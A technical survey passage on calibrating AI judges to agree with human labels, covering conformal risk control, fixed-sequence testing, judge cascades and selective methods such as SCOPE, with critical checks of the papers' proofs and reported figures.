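1. **The imaginary rule.** Let λ′ be the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α.
2. **Exchangeability.** The threshold λ′ depends on which n + 1 cases there are, but not on their order. Given those cases, each is equally likely to be the one in the last position. The expected loss of the last case at λ′ is therefore the average loss of all n + 1 cases at λ′, which is at most α.
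3. **The extra 1/(n + 1).** The real rule doesn't know the last label, so it assumes the largest possible loss, 1. Any threshold that satisfies the real rule then satisfies the imaginary one too, whatever the label turns out to be. Since λ′ is the lowest threshold that satisfies the imaginary rule, λ̂ must be at least as high as λ′.
4. **The monotone loss.** A higher threshold never has a higher loss. The loss of the last case at λ̂ is therefore no greater than its loss at λ′, and its expected value is at most α.

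The original theorem covers continuous ranges of λ and needs a technical condition on how the loss jumps. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) proves the version for a finite grid, which doesn't need that condition.

The correction for the unknown label is very small, lowering the number of errors allowed in the running example from 50 to 49. With α = 0.10, nine labelled cases can be enough to accept some verdicts, provided none of those accepted is wrong, since (0 + 1)/10 = 0.10. Learn then test needs at least 22 accepted verdicts for its guarantee. It also assumes independent cases, while the proof above uses only exchangeability.

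The margin can be small because the guarantee applies to the average loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this average is at least α − 2/(n + 1) if the cases are independent, the scores are continuously distributed, the thresholds cover a continuous range, and the judge can't meet the limit by accepting everything. For 500 labels and α = 0.10, the average joint error rate would lie between 9.6% and 10%. If the average is this close to the limit, many calibration sets must give a rate above it.

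In one experiment in "Conformal Risk Control", a model marked the pixels of intestinal polyps in medical images, and the rule had to keep the share of missed polyp pixels at or below 10%. The experiment used 1,000 images for calibration and the other 781 for testing, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The mean share of missed pixels was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits would have been above 10%, though part of the spread between splits comes from the limited size of the test sets.

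### What the joint error rate means for a user

The accepted error rate in the running example is 10.9%, above the target, because the loss counts an abstention as a success. The weaker guarantee, which holds only on average, isn't the cause. The method of Bates and colleagues gives a high-probability guarantee and also selects 0.70 when applied to the same loss. If the true joint error rate at 0.70 were 10%, 500 cases would contain 36 or fewer accepted errors only about 2% of the time.

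With a limit of 10% on the joint rate and 66% coverage, up to 15% of accepted verdicts could be wrong (10%/0.66). A finer grid would raise the error rate among accepted verdicts in the running example, because the rule could keep lowering the threshold until it reached 49 errors. The 170 verdicts with scores below 0.70 contain 74 errors. If those errors were spread evenly among the 170, the rule would accept about 360 verdicts, of which 13.6% would be wrong.

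Whether this is a problem depends on what happens to the cases where the judge abstains. Suppose the team sends them all to a human and trains a model on the combined labels. In the calibration set, the judge supplies 330 labels, of which 36 disagree with humans, and people supply the other 170. The joint error rate is then 36/500 = 7.2%, and this is the rate the team should limit. But if the team drops the abstentions and publishes only the judge's verdicts, 36/330 = 10.9% of the published verdicts disagree with humans.

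Later work treats these as separate goals. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) distinguishes the total risk over all accepted cases from the risk per accepted case. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes conformal risk control as bounding only a "non-selective expected loss", and aims to jointly certify the error rate among accepted cases and the share of cases accepted. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines abstention with prediction sets and limits the sets' risk on accepted cases. For a judge that compares two answers, though, a set containing both would be no more useful than an abstention.

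### When the loss is not monotone

A user could try to control the accepted error rate by feeding a different loss into the same formula. An accepted error rate of at most α means that

P(accepted and wrong) − α × P(accepted) ≤ 0

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, adds α to both sides to get a loss whose average must be at most α. For α = 0.10, it compares with the usual loss as follows:

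| Outcome | Loss for the joint error rate | Loss for the accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Accepted and right | 0 | 0 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0.10 |

The only change is that an abstention now has a loss of 0.10, which breaks step 4 of the proof. Raising the threshold past a wrong verdict lowers the loss on that case from 1 to 0.10, but raising it past a right verdict increases the loss from 0 to 0.10. The real threshold λ̂ is still at least as high as λ′, but a higher threshold may now have a higher loss.

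Angelopoulos and colleagues proved in 2022 that, without monotonicity, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. Aldirawi and colleagues analyse the example behind this result. It has many bad thresholds, each with an average loss of p, and their losses are independent. If each one passes by chance with probability q, at least one of m passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. For p = 0.20, α = 0.10 and 50 labels, q is 1.85%. The expected loss is then 3.4% with 10 bad thresholds and 16.9% with 100.

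An AI judge would do better than in this example, because neighbouring thresholds share most of their accepted verdicts, so their chances of passing are not independent. The example still shows the problem of picking a threshold that passes by luck, which the monotone loss protected against and the Bonferroni correction also addresses.

One suggested repair replaces the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any higher one. This restores monotonicity and the guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend it only for losses that are nearly monotone. It is useless for the accepted error rate. Every right verdict becomes an abstention at some higher threshold, so the loss for that verdict would be 0.10 at every threshold. The average loss would then be at least 0.10 throughout, the correction for the unknown label would push it over the limit, and the judge would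 always abstain.

Aldirawi and colleagues instead calculate how far the expected loss can exceed α. For independent cases, a grid of m thresholds and a loss between 0 and 1, the excess is at most

D = √(ln(2m)/2n) + 1/(2√(2n ln(2m)))

provided that the highest threshold has an average loss of at most α, which always abstaining does. They also prove that, for this rule, the excess can't shrink faster than √(ln m / n) in general.

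With 500 labels and six thresholds (the five in the running example and one for always abstaining), D is 0.060. With the new loss, the formula gives a threshold of 0.80. The loss is an average over all cases, so we divide D by coverage to bound the error rate among accepted verdicts. At 48% coverage, the bound is 10% + 6.0%/0.48 = 22.5%. The judge's error rate is 22.0% when it never abstains, so this guarantee is useless. Reducing the excess over 10% to two percentage points at 50% coverage would take about 18,000 labels.

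The paper also gives an exact guarantee for a user who runs the rule at the stricter level α − D, but only if the average loss at the highest threshold is below α − D. The highest threshold means always abstaining, which has a loss of exactly α, so it doesn't meet this condition.

Angelopoulos instead splits the proof into two parts. First, a monotone loss makes the rule stable, meaning that including or leaving out the test case doesn't make the average loss worse. Second, a stable rule has an expected loss of at most α. The second part doesn't require a monotone loss, so any nearly stable rule has nearly the same guarantee.

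For the accepted error rate, the rule he analyses takes the lowest threshold at which the observed accepted error rate is at most α. This is the obvious rule that picked 0.80 in the running example. Suppose that removing any one case moves the chosen threshold by at most K places in the ranking by confidence. The expected loss then exceeds α by at most

β = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

E[K] is small if the accepted error rate crosses α quickly as the threshold falls. It can be large if the rate stays close to α over a wide range of thresholds, because a single label can then move the threshold far.

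The paper's accuracy guarantee subtracts β directly from 1 − α, which appears to be a slip. Like D, β measures the excess per case, so it has to be divided by coverage before it applies to accepted verdicts. If E[K] were 2 in the running example, β would be 0.7%, and the excess among accepted verdicts at 48% coverage could be 1.5 percentage points.

In an experiment on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, Angelopoulos estimated β at 0.006 by resampling the calibration data. Over 100 resamplings, the obvious rule had an accuracy just below 90%, and a version that aimed for α − β had an accuracy slightly above 90%. Learn then test was much more conservative, as expected, because it has to meet the target in 90% of calibration sets and not just on average. Angelopoulos hasn't proved that the resampling estimate of β is reliable. The effect of β also grows as coverage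 falls. A β of 0.006 allows the error rate to exceed its target by one percentage point at 60% coverage and by five points at 12%.

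## The first human agreement guarantee for AI judges, 2024 to 2025

Jung and colleagues wanted a guarantee on the accepted error rate itself. In *Trust or Escalate*, released in July 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, they applied fixed-sequence testing to AI judges that compare two answers. They also proposed a new confidence score and a way to use cheap judges for the easier pairs. The guarantee for a single judge is sound, although the printed proof omits a step. The experimental figures are harder to accept because several don't fit the method described.

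### The calibration rule and its proof

The user chooses λ by fixed-sequence testing with the exact binomial bound, starting at a high threshold. Jung and colleagues suggest starting at 0.999. The chosen threshold, λ̂, is the last one tested before the first failure. In the running example, λ̂ is 0.90.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets,

P(verdict = human label | c(x) ≥ λ̂) ≥ 1 − α

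Write R(λ) for the true accepted error rate at λ and U(λ) for its upper bound. The printed proof has two parts:

1. At a fixed λ, the number of errors among the accepted verdicts is binomial, so R(λ) > U(λ) with probability at most δ.
2. The rule ensures that U(λ̂) ≤ α. Jung and colleagues conclude that R(λ̂) ≤ U(λ̂) ≤ α with probability at least 1 − δ.

Part 1 is about a threshold fixed in advance, but Part 2 applies it to λ̂, which depends on the calibration set. Part 2 also never uses the fact that the procedure stops at the first failure, so the same argument would "prove" that a user can safely test any number of thresholds and keep whichever one passes. The five thresholds just above the target showed that this is false.

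*Learn then Test* supplies the missing step. The procedure can choose a bad threshold only if it passes λ\*, the first bad one in the order. Since λ\* doesn't depend on the calibration set, part 1 applies to it, so the procedure passes λ\* with probability at most δ. This proves Theorem 1, provided the user fixes the list of thresholds beforehand.

The printed version claims both R(λ̂) ≤ α and R(λ̂) ≤ U(λ̂), but the repaired proof shows only the first. Suppose there are two thresholds, one with a true error rate far below α and one with a rate just above it. The first threshold's bound can be too low in 10% of calibration sets, and the second threshold can pass by luck in another 10%. The bound at the chosen threshold would then be wrong in up to 20% of calibration sets. So the team in the running example can claim an error rate of at most 10% at its threshold of 0.90, but it can't quote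 the bound of 8.5% with the same confidence.

Badshah and colleagues object that exact bounds combined with fixed-sequence testing meet the target only by rejecting a large fraction of cases. Jung and colleagues respond by adding more judges and trying to improve the confidence score.

### Simulated Annotators

The confidence score is called Simulated Annotators. The user puts a few examples of one person's past preferences in the prompt and asks the judge to predict which answer that person would prefer. The user repeats this for several people, typically five with five examples each, and averages the probabilities that the judge assigns to each answer. The answer with the higher average is the verdict, and its average is the confidence, so confidence is low when the simulated people disagree. For GPT-4-turbo, using this score instead of the token probability from a single prompt reduced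 the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 21.7 to 9.5 percentage points on AlpacaEval, a set of instruction-following answers, and from 19.6 to 3.9 points on TL;DR, a set of summaries of online posts. However, most of the improvement seems to have little to do with simulating real people. When Jung and colleagues replaced the preferences in the prompts with random ones, the gaps were still only 11.3 and 7.9 points, so 85% and 75% of the improvement remained.

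### A cascade of judges

Jung and colleagues arrange several judges in a cascade, from cheapest to most expensive. If the first judge is confident enough, the cascade uses its verdict. Otherwise, the pair goes to the second judge, which has its own threshold, and so on. If the last judge isn't confident enough either, the cascade abstains.

The user calibrates the judges in the same order. With three judges, each gets a failure probability of δ/3 and a calibration set of the pairs on which all earlier judges abstained. The accepted error rate of the whole cascade is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it can exceed α only if at least one judge's rate does. The probability of that is at most δ, the sum of the three failure probabilities.

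Splitting δ makes each test stricter. With α = δ = 0.10, the first judge needs at least 33 accepted verdicts, instead of 22, to pass with no errors. In the running example, the threshold of 0.90 would still pass narrowly, with a p-value of 0.031 against a limit of δ/3 = 0.033. In a cascade of four judges, the threshold would fail, and the first judge's coverage would drop from 30% to 12%.

### Using the same labels for the next judge

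The pairs that reach the second judge depend on the first judge's threshold, which the user chose with the same labels. Jung and colleagues calibrate the second judge as if those pairs came from a group fixed in advance. Strictly speaking, this needs a further correction.

Suppose the judge in the running example is the first of three. It passes at a threshold of 0.90 and fails at 0.80, so the team calibrates the second judge on the other 350 pairs. Ninety of these have scores from 0.80 up to 0.90, and the first judge made 11 errors on them. If it had made 7 or fewer, 0.80 would have passed and the second judge would not have received those 90 pairs. The procedure therefore tends to send pairs from this range to the second judge in calibration sets where the first judge happened to do badly on them.

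The effect on the guarantee depends on how the two judges' errors are related. If both judges tend to fail on the same pairs, the second judge is tested on an unluckily hard sample, which makes the test conservative. This is probably the usual situation, since ambiguous pairs are hard for any judge. But if the second judge tends to be right where the first is wrong, the test will overstate its accuracy. With two possible stopping points for the first judge, one can construct cases in which the second judge's chance of wrongly passing is nearly 2δ/3 instead of δ/3. Without further assumptions, the best general upper bound on this chance is δ/3 times the number of possible stopping points.

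A user could remove the problem by collecting new labels for each judge, or by dividing δ/3 by the number of possible stopping points. Leaving a gap between the judges requires neither new labels nor a correction. The first judge's tests, up to and including the failure at 0.80, used only pairs with scores of 0.80 or more, so the 260 pairs below 0.80 are still independent draws from the population of such pairs, whatever those tests found. The second judge can be calibrated on these pairs at δ/3, provided it judges only cases where the first judge's score is below 0.80.

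Cases in the gap between 0.80 and 0.90 would go to a human. That is 18% of all cases here, but a finer grid narrows the gap. With thresholds 0.01 apart, the gap would contain about nine of the 500 pairs.

### The experiments

Jung and colleagues used a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo on three datasets:

- TL;DR, where several people had compared each pair of summaries.
- ChatArena, a sample of about 5,200 pairs from Chatbot Arena with one human vote each.
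- Auto-J, a smaller benchmark for testing judges, in which the human label can also be a tie.

Each experiment used 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets. The calibration set had 500 labels (392 for Auto-J). A run succeeded if the agreement rate on the accepted test cases was at least the target. With δ set to 0.1, at least 90% of runs should succeed, apart from chance variation in the test sets.

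The main comparison is with GPT-4 under the obvious rule.

| Dataset and target agreement | Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | GPT-4, obvious rule | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| TL;DR, 90% | Cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| ChatArena, 85% | GPT-4, obvious rule | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| ChatArena, 85% | Cascade | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J, 80% | GPT-4, obvious rule | 42.9% | 56.5% |
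| Auto-J, 80% | Cascade | 42.6% | 90.2% |

As expected, the obvious rule missed the target in about half of the runs. The cascade reportedly met it in just over 90% of runs at about the same coverage. GPT-4 supplied only 43.5% of the cascade's verdicts on TL;DR, 28.9% on Auto-J and 17.5% on ChatArena. Without abstaining, GPT-4 agreed with the human label on only 63.2% of Auto-J, perhaps because of the ties.

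Coverage fell sharply as the target for human agreement rose. On TL;DR, the cascade covered 77.9% of cases at a target of 80%, 55.7% at 90% and 28.9% at 95%.

The cascade can also save money, depending on the number of simulated annotators. With one simulated annotator and a target of 85% on ChatArena, it cost 65.5% as much in API fees as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With five, it cost 2.85 times as much as asking GPT-4 once, and coverage rose only from 60.9% to 63.2%. Jung and colleagues describe a saving of about 40%, but their baseline GPT-4 judge also simulates five annotators. A cascade of only Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8×7B and GPT-3.5 covered 68.3% of cases at a target of 80% and cost 12.6% as much as GPT-4.

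**Unseen models.** A developer often has labels for answers from existing models and wants to evaluate a new one. To imitate this, Jung and colleagues split ChatArena into two parts with no evaluated models in common, calibrated on one and tested on the other. The guarantee doesn't cover this situation, because the calibration and test cases come from different sources. The reported success rate was still between 90.7% and 92.5% for targets from 75% to 90%. Coverage fell from 63.2% to 55.4% at a target of 85%, and from 48.1% to 31.8% at 90%. Both parts came from the same website and the same kind of user, so this is a fairly mild change.

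**Pairs on which the cascade abstains.** Jung and colleagues also had three to five people annotate each of 600 ChatArena pairs. The share of annotators who chose the majority answer averaged 0.902 for pairs that the cascade accepted and 0.815 for pairs on which it abstained. The gap is larger than it looks, because with so few annotators, people choosing at random would score between 0.69 and 0.75. The two groups of pairs did not differ significantly in the relative length of the answers or in how many words the answers shared. So the cascade seems to abstain more often on pairs that people find debatable.

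The theorem applies to any judge, but the coverage and cost figures are for models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of what a current model would achieve.

### Do the reported figures fit the method?

On ChatArena, the cascade's agreement averaged 85.8% over the 1,000 runs, and 91% of runs met the 85% target. This average looks oddly low, because with 500 labels the exact bound should have made it much higher.

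At 63.2% coverage, about 316 of the 500 calibration verdicts are accepted. If they all came from one judge, tested at the full δ of 0.10, at most 38 could disagree with the human labels, so the observed agreement rate would have to be at least 88.0%.

The requirement is stricter for the cascade, because each judge has only δ/3 and has to pass on its own verdicts. Going by the reported shares, Mistral-7B would supply about 75 of the 316 verdicts, GPT-3.5 about 186 and GPT-4 about 55. They could make at most 5, 18 and 3 errors. That is 26 errors in total, or an agreement rate of 91.8%. The same calculation for the other two datasets gives a similar picture:

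| Dataset and target | Reported mean agreement | Required in calibration, one judge | Required in calibration, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatArena, 85% | 85.8% | 88.0% | 91.8% |
| TL;DR, 90% | 90.9% | 92.5% | 96.8% |
| Auto-J, 80% | 82.1% | 84.4% | 91.0% |

These calculations use average coverage and shares, so the exact requirement would vary from run to run. Agreement can also be lower on new cases than on the calibration set used to choose the threshold, but this can't explain the gap. With 316 accepted verdicts, a threshold with a true agreement rate of 85.8% would pass the one-judge test in only about 15% of calibration sets. If agreement falls steadily as the threshold falls, a run can end at or below that threshold only if the threshold passes. About 85% of runs should therefore end with a true agreement rate above 85.8%, and the cascade's stricter tests should make that share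 higher. A cascade calibrated as described should also meet its target in far more than 91% of runs.

Another comparison on ChatArena, with a target of 80%, doesn't fit for a different reason. GPT-4 without abstention averaged 77.8% agreement and reached 80% in 13.9% of runs. If the results follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about two percentage points, all of it from the choice of test cases, since no threshold is involved. The cascade gave verdicts on 77.6% of cases, so its agreement rate should vary at least about as much. But it averaged 80.2% and reached 80% in 90.5% of runs, which would require a standard deviation of about 0.15 points.

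On ChatArena, Mistral-7B covered 0.0% of cases under the obvious rule but 15% of all cases in the cascade, where it goes first and has to pass a stricter, exact test. The same thing happens on TL;DR (5.6% against 15.8%) and Auto-J (12.1% against 21.0%). This is impossible if the baseline and the cascade used the same confidence score, because any threshold that passes the exact test also has an observed error rate below α, which is all the obvious rule requires. The baselines may have used a weaker score, such as token probability, but their description doesn't name one. If they did, the comparison between the cascade and the baselines mixes the effect of the statistical test with the effect of a better score.

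The version that Jung and colleagues submitted to ICLR doesn't resolve any of this. It has the same coverage and success rates, and it gives two different averages for the same ChatArena experiment, 85.8% in a table and 86.2% in the data behind a figure, both below 88.0%. In the figure data, agreement ranges from 84.3% to 87.3% across the 1,000 runs. With about 316 accepted verdicts per calibration set, chance alone should usually spread the runs over a much wider range.

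The figures therefore don't fit the procedure in the paper. One possible explanation is that the calibration sets were larger than stated. With about 3,300 accepted verdicts, a single judge would need an observed agreement rate of 85.8%, but a cascade with a divided δ would still need about 86.9%. The 3,300 verdicts are roughly 63.2% of the full ChatArena sample, though that may be a coincidence. Settling this would require a rerun on the original confidence scores.

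None of this affects Theorem 1, which rests on the proof. But the success rates of 90% to 91% are weak evidence that the method works as described. The coverage figures are also probably too optimistic for a team with 500 labels, since a stricter threshold would accept fewer verdicts.

### A learned confidence score

A better confidence score can recover some coverage. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to produce one in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They start from the same five simulated annotators with five examples each, but run the judge with every possible selection of one annotator's examples. Five examples can be combined in 31 ways, so five annotators give 155 prompts. The network combines the 155 resulting probabilities into a single confidence score.

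The training data consist of pairs of cases, one where the judge agreed with the human label and one where it did not. The network is penalised when it doesn't score the first case higher than the second by at least a margin γ. A wide margin makes the ranking more likely to hold up on new cases, but is harder to achieve. The training procedure therefore adjusts γ as it goes, by minimising

ranking loss at margin γ + β × (size of the network's weights) / γ

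where β is a small constant that sets how much the second term counts.

The formula comes from a theorem that bounds the probability of misordering a new pair of cases. The theorem motivates the method, but its bound is not useful at this scale. With three layers of width 64, weight matrices of norm 1 and the experiments' 5,000 training pairs, the bound's second term is above 1 even before it is multiplied by its unspecified constant. The theorem also assumes independent pairs, but Jin and colleagues drew their 5,000 pairs from about 3,000 cases, so many pairs share a case.

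The network ranks cases better than Simulated Annotators. With Llama3-70B as the judge on AlpacaEval, the learned score misordered 27.8% of the test pairs, compared with 38.4% for Simulated Annotators. A network trained without the adaptive margin misordered 32.4%, so more than half of the improvement came from learning on labelled data. On Chatbot Arena the improvement was smaller, with the share of misordered pairs falling from 26.5% to 21.7%.

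Jin and colleagues then used the learned score in Jung and colleagues' cascade, with a target of 85% human agreement, 500 calibration labels, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 random splits. The table below shows results for a cascade of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, and each cell gives the coverage, then the share of runs that met the target. HH-RLHF is a set of answers that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness.

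| Dataset | Token probability | Simulated Annotators | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 37.6%, 86.9% | 34.1%, 90.8% | 38.4%, 94.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 58.6%, 0.0% | 31.0%, 46.9% | 36.9%, 51.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 56.2%, 87.1% | 51.8%, 90.2% | 56.4%, 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 43.8%, 74.9% | 45.8%, 73.6% | 47.6%, 79.2% |

The learned score had the highest success rate on every dataset. Its success rates were lower with a second cascade, which began with Mistral-7B, ranging from 42.8% to 82.1%, below the promised 90%.

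### Does the guarantee assume monotonicity?

Jin and colleagues attribute the low success rates to a hidden assumption in the 2024 guarantee: monotonicity, meaning that more confident verdicts are less likely to disagree with humans. They show that real scores can violate this assumption. On Chatbot Arena with Llama3-8B as the judge, for instance, the agreement rate rose steadily with the threshold under the learned score but not under Simulated Annotators.

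The claim has some basis in the original paper. Jung and colleagues write that the error rate tends to rise as the threshold falls, and that this allows them to use fixed-sequence testing. They also say that their proof extends one by Bates and colleagues, whose method does need the risk to move in one direction.

But the completed proof doesn't use monotonicity. As with the three thresholds whose true error rates were 4%, 12% and 6%, a score that ranks cases badly reduces coverage, but the guarantee still holds.

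Non-monotone scores therefore can't explain the failures in the table. With token probability on HH-RLHF, for example, average coverage was 58.6% and no run met the target. Since coverage can't exceed 100% in any run, at least 58.6% of the runs must have accepted some verdicts and still missed the target. Under the theorem, only about 10% of runs can have a true agreement rate below the target. Random variation in the test sets could make some runs that only just meet the target appear to fail, perhaps half of them in an extreme case, but not all of them.

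Something else must have gone wrong. Either the calibration rule in the experiments differed from the one in the paper, or the calibration and test cases were not comparable. Choosing the lowest threshold that passes anywhere on the list, instead of stopping at the first failure, would make the results sensitive to non-monotone scores, but the success rate still should not be zero. Jin and colleagues link to a public code repository, so other researchers could check the calibration step.

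They also treat the monotonicity assumption as equivalent to a perfect ranking, in which every verdict that agrees with humans scores higher than every verdict that doesn't. The assumption is much weaker, since it only requires the error rate among accepted verdicts to rise steadily as the threshold falls. The judge in the running example meets this requirement across all five thresholds, with an error rate that rises from 1.7% at 0.95 to 22.0% at 0.50. Yet if we pair each of its 390 right verdicts with each of its 110 wrong ones, the wrong verdict has the higher score in at least 13% of the pairs.

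The learned score is mainly useful for raising coverage. On Chatbot Arena it raised coverage from 51.8% to 56.4% in the first cascade, though the doubts about the calibration apply to that figure too. But the user needs about 3,000 extra training cases with human labels, six times the size of the calibration set, and must run each judge 155 times on every pair it scores, compared with five times for Simulated Annotators.

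## Guarantees that hold on average, 2024 to 2026

In the running example, fixed-sequence testing gave the team a threshold of 0.90 and 30% coverage because it has to meet the target in at least 90% of calibration sets. Conformal risk control accepted more verdicts by meeting its target only on average, but that target was for the joint error rate. Two later methods aim to control the error rate among accepted verdicts, also on average. One has a sound proof, while the other relies on a false theorem, though its threshold rule has more merit than the theorem.

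### Selecting verdicts from a batch

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, start with n labelled calibration cases and a batch of m new cases without labels. Their method selects the outputs in the batch that probably meet some standard, such as agreement with a human. Applied to an AI judge, it gives each new verdict a conformal p-value

p = (1 + W(c)) / (n + 1)

where c is the verdict's confidence score and W(c) is the number of wrong calibration verdicts with a score of c or more. This is roughly the joint error rate that the judge would have with a threshold of c, plus one extra error as a safety margin.

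The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical tool from 1995, then determines how many verdicts to select. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and selects the verdicts with the k smallest p-values. Since k/m is the coverage within the batch, the condition keeps the estimated joint error rate at or below α times the coverage, which is another way of limiting the accepted error rate to α.

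Suppose the team in the running example has a batch of 1,000 new pairs, and 480 of them score 0.80 or more. A pair that scores exactly 0.80 has a p-value of (1 + 19)/501 = 0.040, and the limit is 0.10 × 480/1,000 = 0.048, so all 480 pass. If 660 pairs score 0.70 or more, the limit at 0.70 is 0.066, and the p-value of 0.074 is above it. Among the five thresholds, the method therefore stops at 0.80.

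The quantity it controls is the false discovery rate (FDR):

FDR = E[ wrong selected verdicts / max(selected verdicts, 1) ]

The average is over calibration sets and batches. Because of the maximum in the denominator, a batch with no selected cases counts as having an error rate of zero. Gui and colleagues prove that the FDR is at most α if each new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases and no scores are tied.

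How well the FDR measures the error rate among accepted verdicts depends on the size of the batch. In a batch of one, the fraction of accepted verdicts that are wrong is 1 if the verdict is selected and wrong, and 0 otherwise, so the FDR is the joint error rate. The method then accepts the verdict if its p-value is at most 0.10. In the running example, this allows a threshold of 0.70, the same one that conformal risk control chose. In a large batch, the fraction is close to the true error rate among accepted verdicts, or zero if the method selects nothing.

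### Why the false discovery rate stays below α

A short proof works by swapping cases. Let S be the number of selected verdicts and W the number of wrong calibration verdicts that score at or above the cut-off.

1. If the verdict on new case j is wrong and selected, it adds 1/S to the share of selected verdicts that are wrong. The cut-off passed the test, so (1 + W)/(n + 1) ≤ αS/m. It follows that 1/S is at most α(n + 1)/m divided by 1 + W.
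2. Now swap case j with one of the W wrong calibration verdicts. Both verdicts are wrong and both score above the cut-off, so the counts at this cut-off and at every lower one stay the same. The method would choose the same cut-off again.
3. Each of the n + 1 cases (the calibration cases and case j) is equally likely to be the new one. Exactly 1 + W of them would be a selected error in that position, so the chance of a selected error is (1 + W)/(n + 1). Multiplying this by the bound from step 1 gives α/m.
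4. Adding up the m new cases gives α.

The proof relies on the swap in step 2, which works because it exchanges one error for another. It doesn't require a monotone loss or divide anything among thresholds.

Gui and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions, among other tasks. They labelled answers automatically, without human judgement, counting an answer as right if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. Averaged over 500 repetitions with batches of 500 answers, the share of selected answers that were wrong stayed within every target they tried. With a 5% target, the method selected about half of the right answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat, but almost none from OPT-13B, which got about half the questions wrong. The targets were missed when answers were instead accepted whenever the model's own estimate of being right was at least 1 − α.

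The method needs the whole batch before it can decide any single case, because the cut-off depends on how many new cases have high scores. This is fine for scoring a finished benchmark, but awkward for a judge that has to handle cases as they arrive.

### The linear expectation constraint and SCOPE

*LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) proposed a rule, called a linear expectation constraint, that sets one threshold from the calibration set alone, and applied it to question answering. *SCOPE* (Badshah and colleagues) adopted the rule for AI judges. Both papers appeared at ICML in 2026.

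The rule computes a score for each threshold on the calibration set. Each accepted correct verdict subtracts α from the score, each accepted error adds 1 − α, and abstentions leave it unchanged. A threshold passes if its score is at most −1, and the user takes the lowest threshold that passes. With α = 0.10, passing requires at least ten accepted correct verdicts, plus nine more for each accepted error.

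| Threshold λ | Right × (−0.1) | Wrong × 0.9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −5.9 | 0.9 | −5.0 |
| 0.90 | −14.2 | 7.2 | −7.0 |
| 0.80 | −22.1 | 17.1 | −5.0 |
| 0.70 | −29.4 | 32.4 | +3.0 |
| 0.50 | −39.0 | 99.0 | +60.0 |

The lowest threshold that passes is 0.80, so the team gets 48% coverage instead of the 30% from fixed-sequence testing. The obvious rule also chose 0.80, and the two rules are very similar. If A verdicts are accepted and W of them are wrong, the sum is W − αA, so the condition is W + 1 ≤ αA. The rule adds one imaginary error and then requires an observed error rate of at most α. The accepted counts at the five thresholds here are all multiples of ten, so this is the same as requiring an observed rate below 10%. If the true error rate at 0.70 is 10.9%, SCOPE would therefore still choose 0.70 or lower in at least 27% of calibration sets. An average guarantee allows this,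 as long as lower error in other calibration sets offsets it.

SCOPE measures confidence with a score called Bidirectional Preference Entropy. The judge sees each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and SCOPE averages the two probabilities it assigns to the same answer. If the judge gives an answer 95% when it comes first but only 25% when it comes second, the average is 60%, and the verdict counts as uncertain. SCOPE then converts the average to entropy, which doesn't change the ranking of cases. For Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, the score ranks a correct verdict as more certain than an incorrect one in 77.7% of such pairs, up from 70.4% with a single order. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figure hardly changed (74.1% to 74.4%). The score requires the judge's token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

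### What the SCOPE experiments found

Badshah and colleagues sampled 2,000 pairs without ties from each of three benchmarks. They used half for calibration and half for testing, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. With α = 0.10, the smallest and largest of the four judges had these average results:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: coverage | Accepted error rate | Llama-3.1-70B: coverage | Accepted error rate |
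|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 24.6% | 9.7% | 54.3% | 9.8% |
| RewardBench | 59.4% | 9.9% | 93.5% | 9.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 43.0% | 9.9% | 58.3% | 9.9% |

The averages are just within the target, so the rule loses almost no coverage. The obvious rule did worse in the same experiments. For Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, it covered only 10.2% of cases, with an average error rate of 11.6%. However, its confidence score was the token probability from a single order, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the better score and how much from the extra error.

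*SCOPE* also reports higher coverage than *Trust or Escalate* on MT-Bench, for example 54.3% against 17.1% with Llama-3.1-70B. This comparison is unfair to the older method. Badshah and colleagues scored its confidence by a majority vote of five simulated annotators, which can take only three values (0.6, 0.8 and 1.0), while Jung and colleagues average the annotators' probabilities to get a continuous score. The two methods also guarantee different things. Wang and colleagues give a better idea of how many correct answers are lost by requiring a high-probability guarantee, because they used the same score for both rules. With Qwen2.5-3B on trivia questions and α = 0.10, their rule accepted 60.0% of the correct answers with an average error rate of 9.9%, while exact binomial bounds accepted 52.2% with an average error rate of 8.8%.

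As with conformal risk control, an average this close to the target means that many individual splits exceed it. *SCOPE* reports that Skywork-Critic, a judge trained specifically to compare answers, had an average accepted error rate of 9.8% on MT-Bench, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 47% of splits would have been above 10%, though some of the spread comes from the limited number of test cases. In a summary for lay readers, Badshah and colleagues write that SCOPE keeps the error rate within the user's budget. Someone who calibrates once and keeps the threshold could read this as a guarantee about that threshold.

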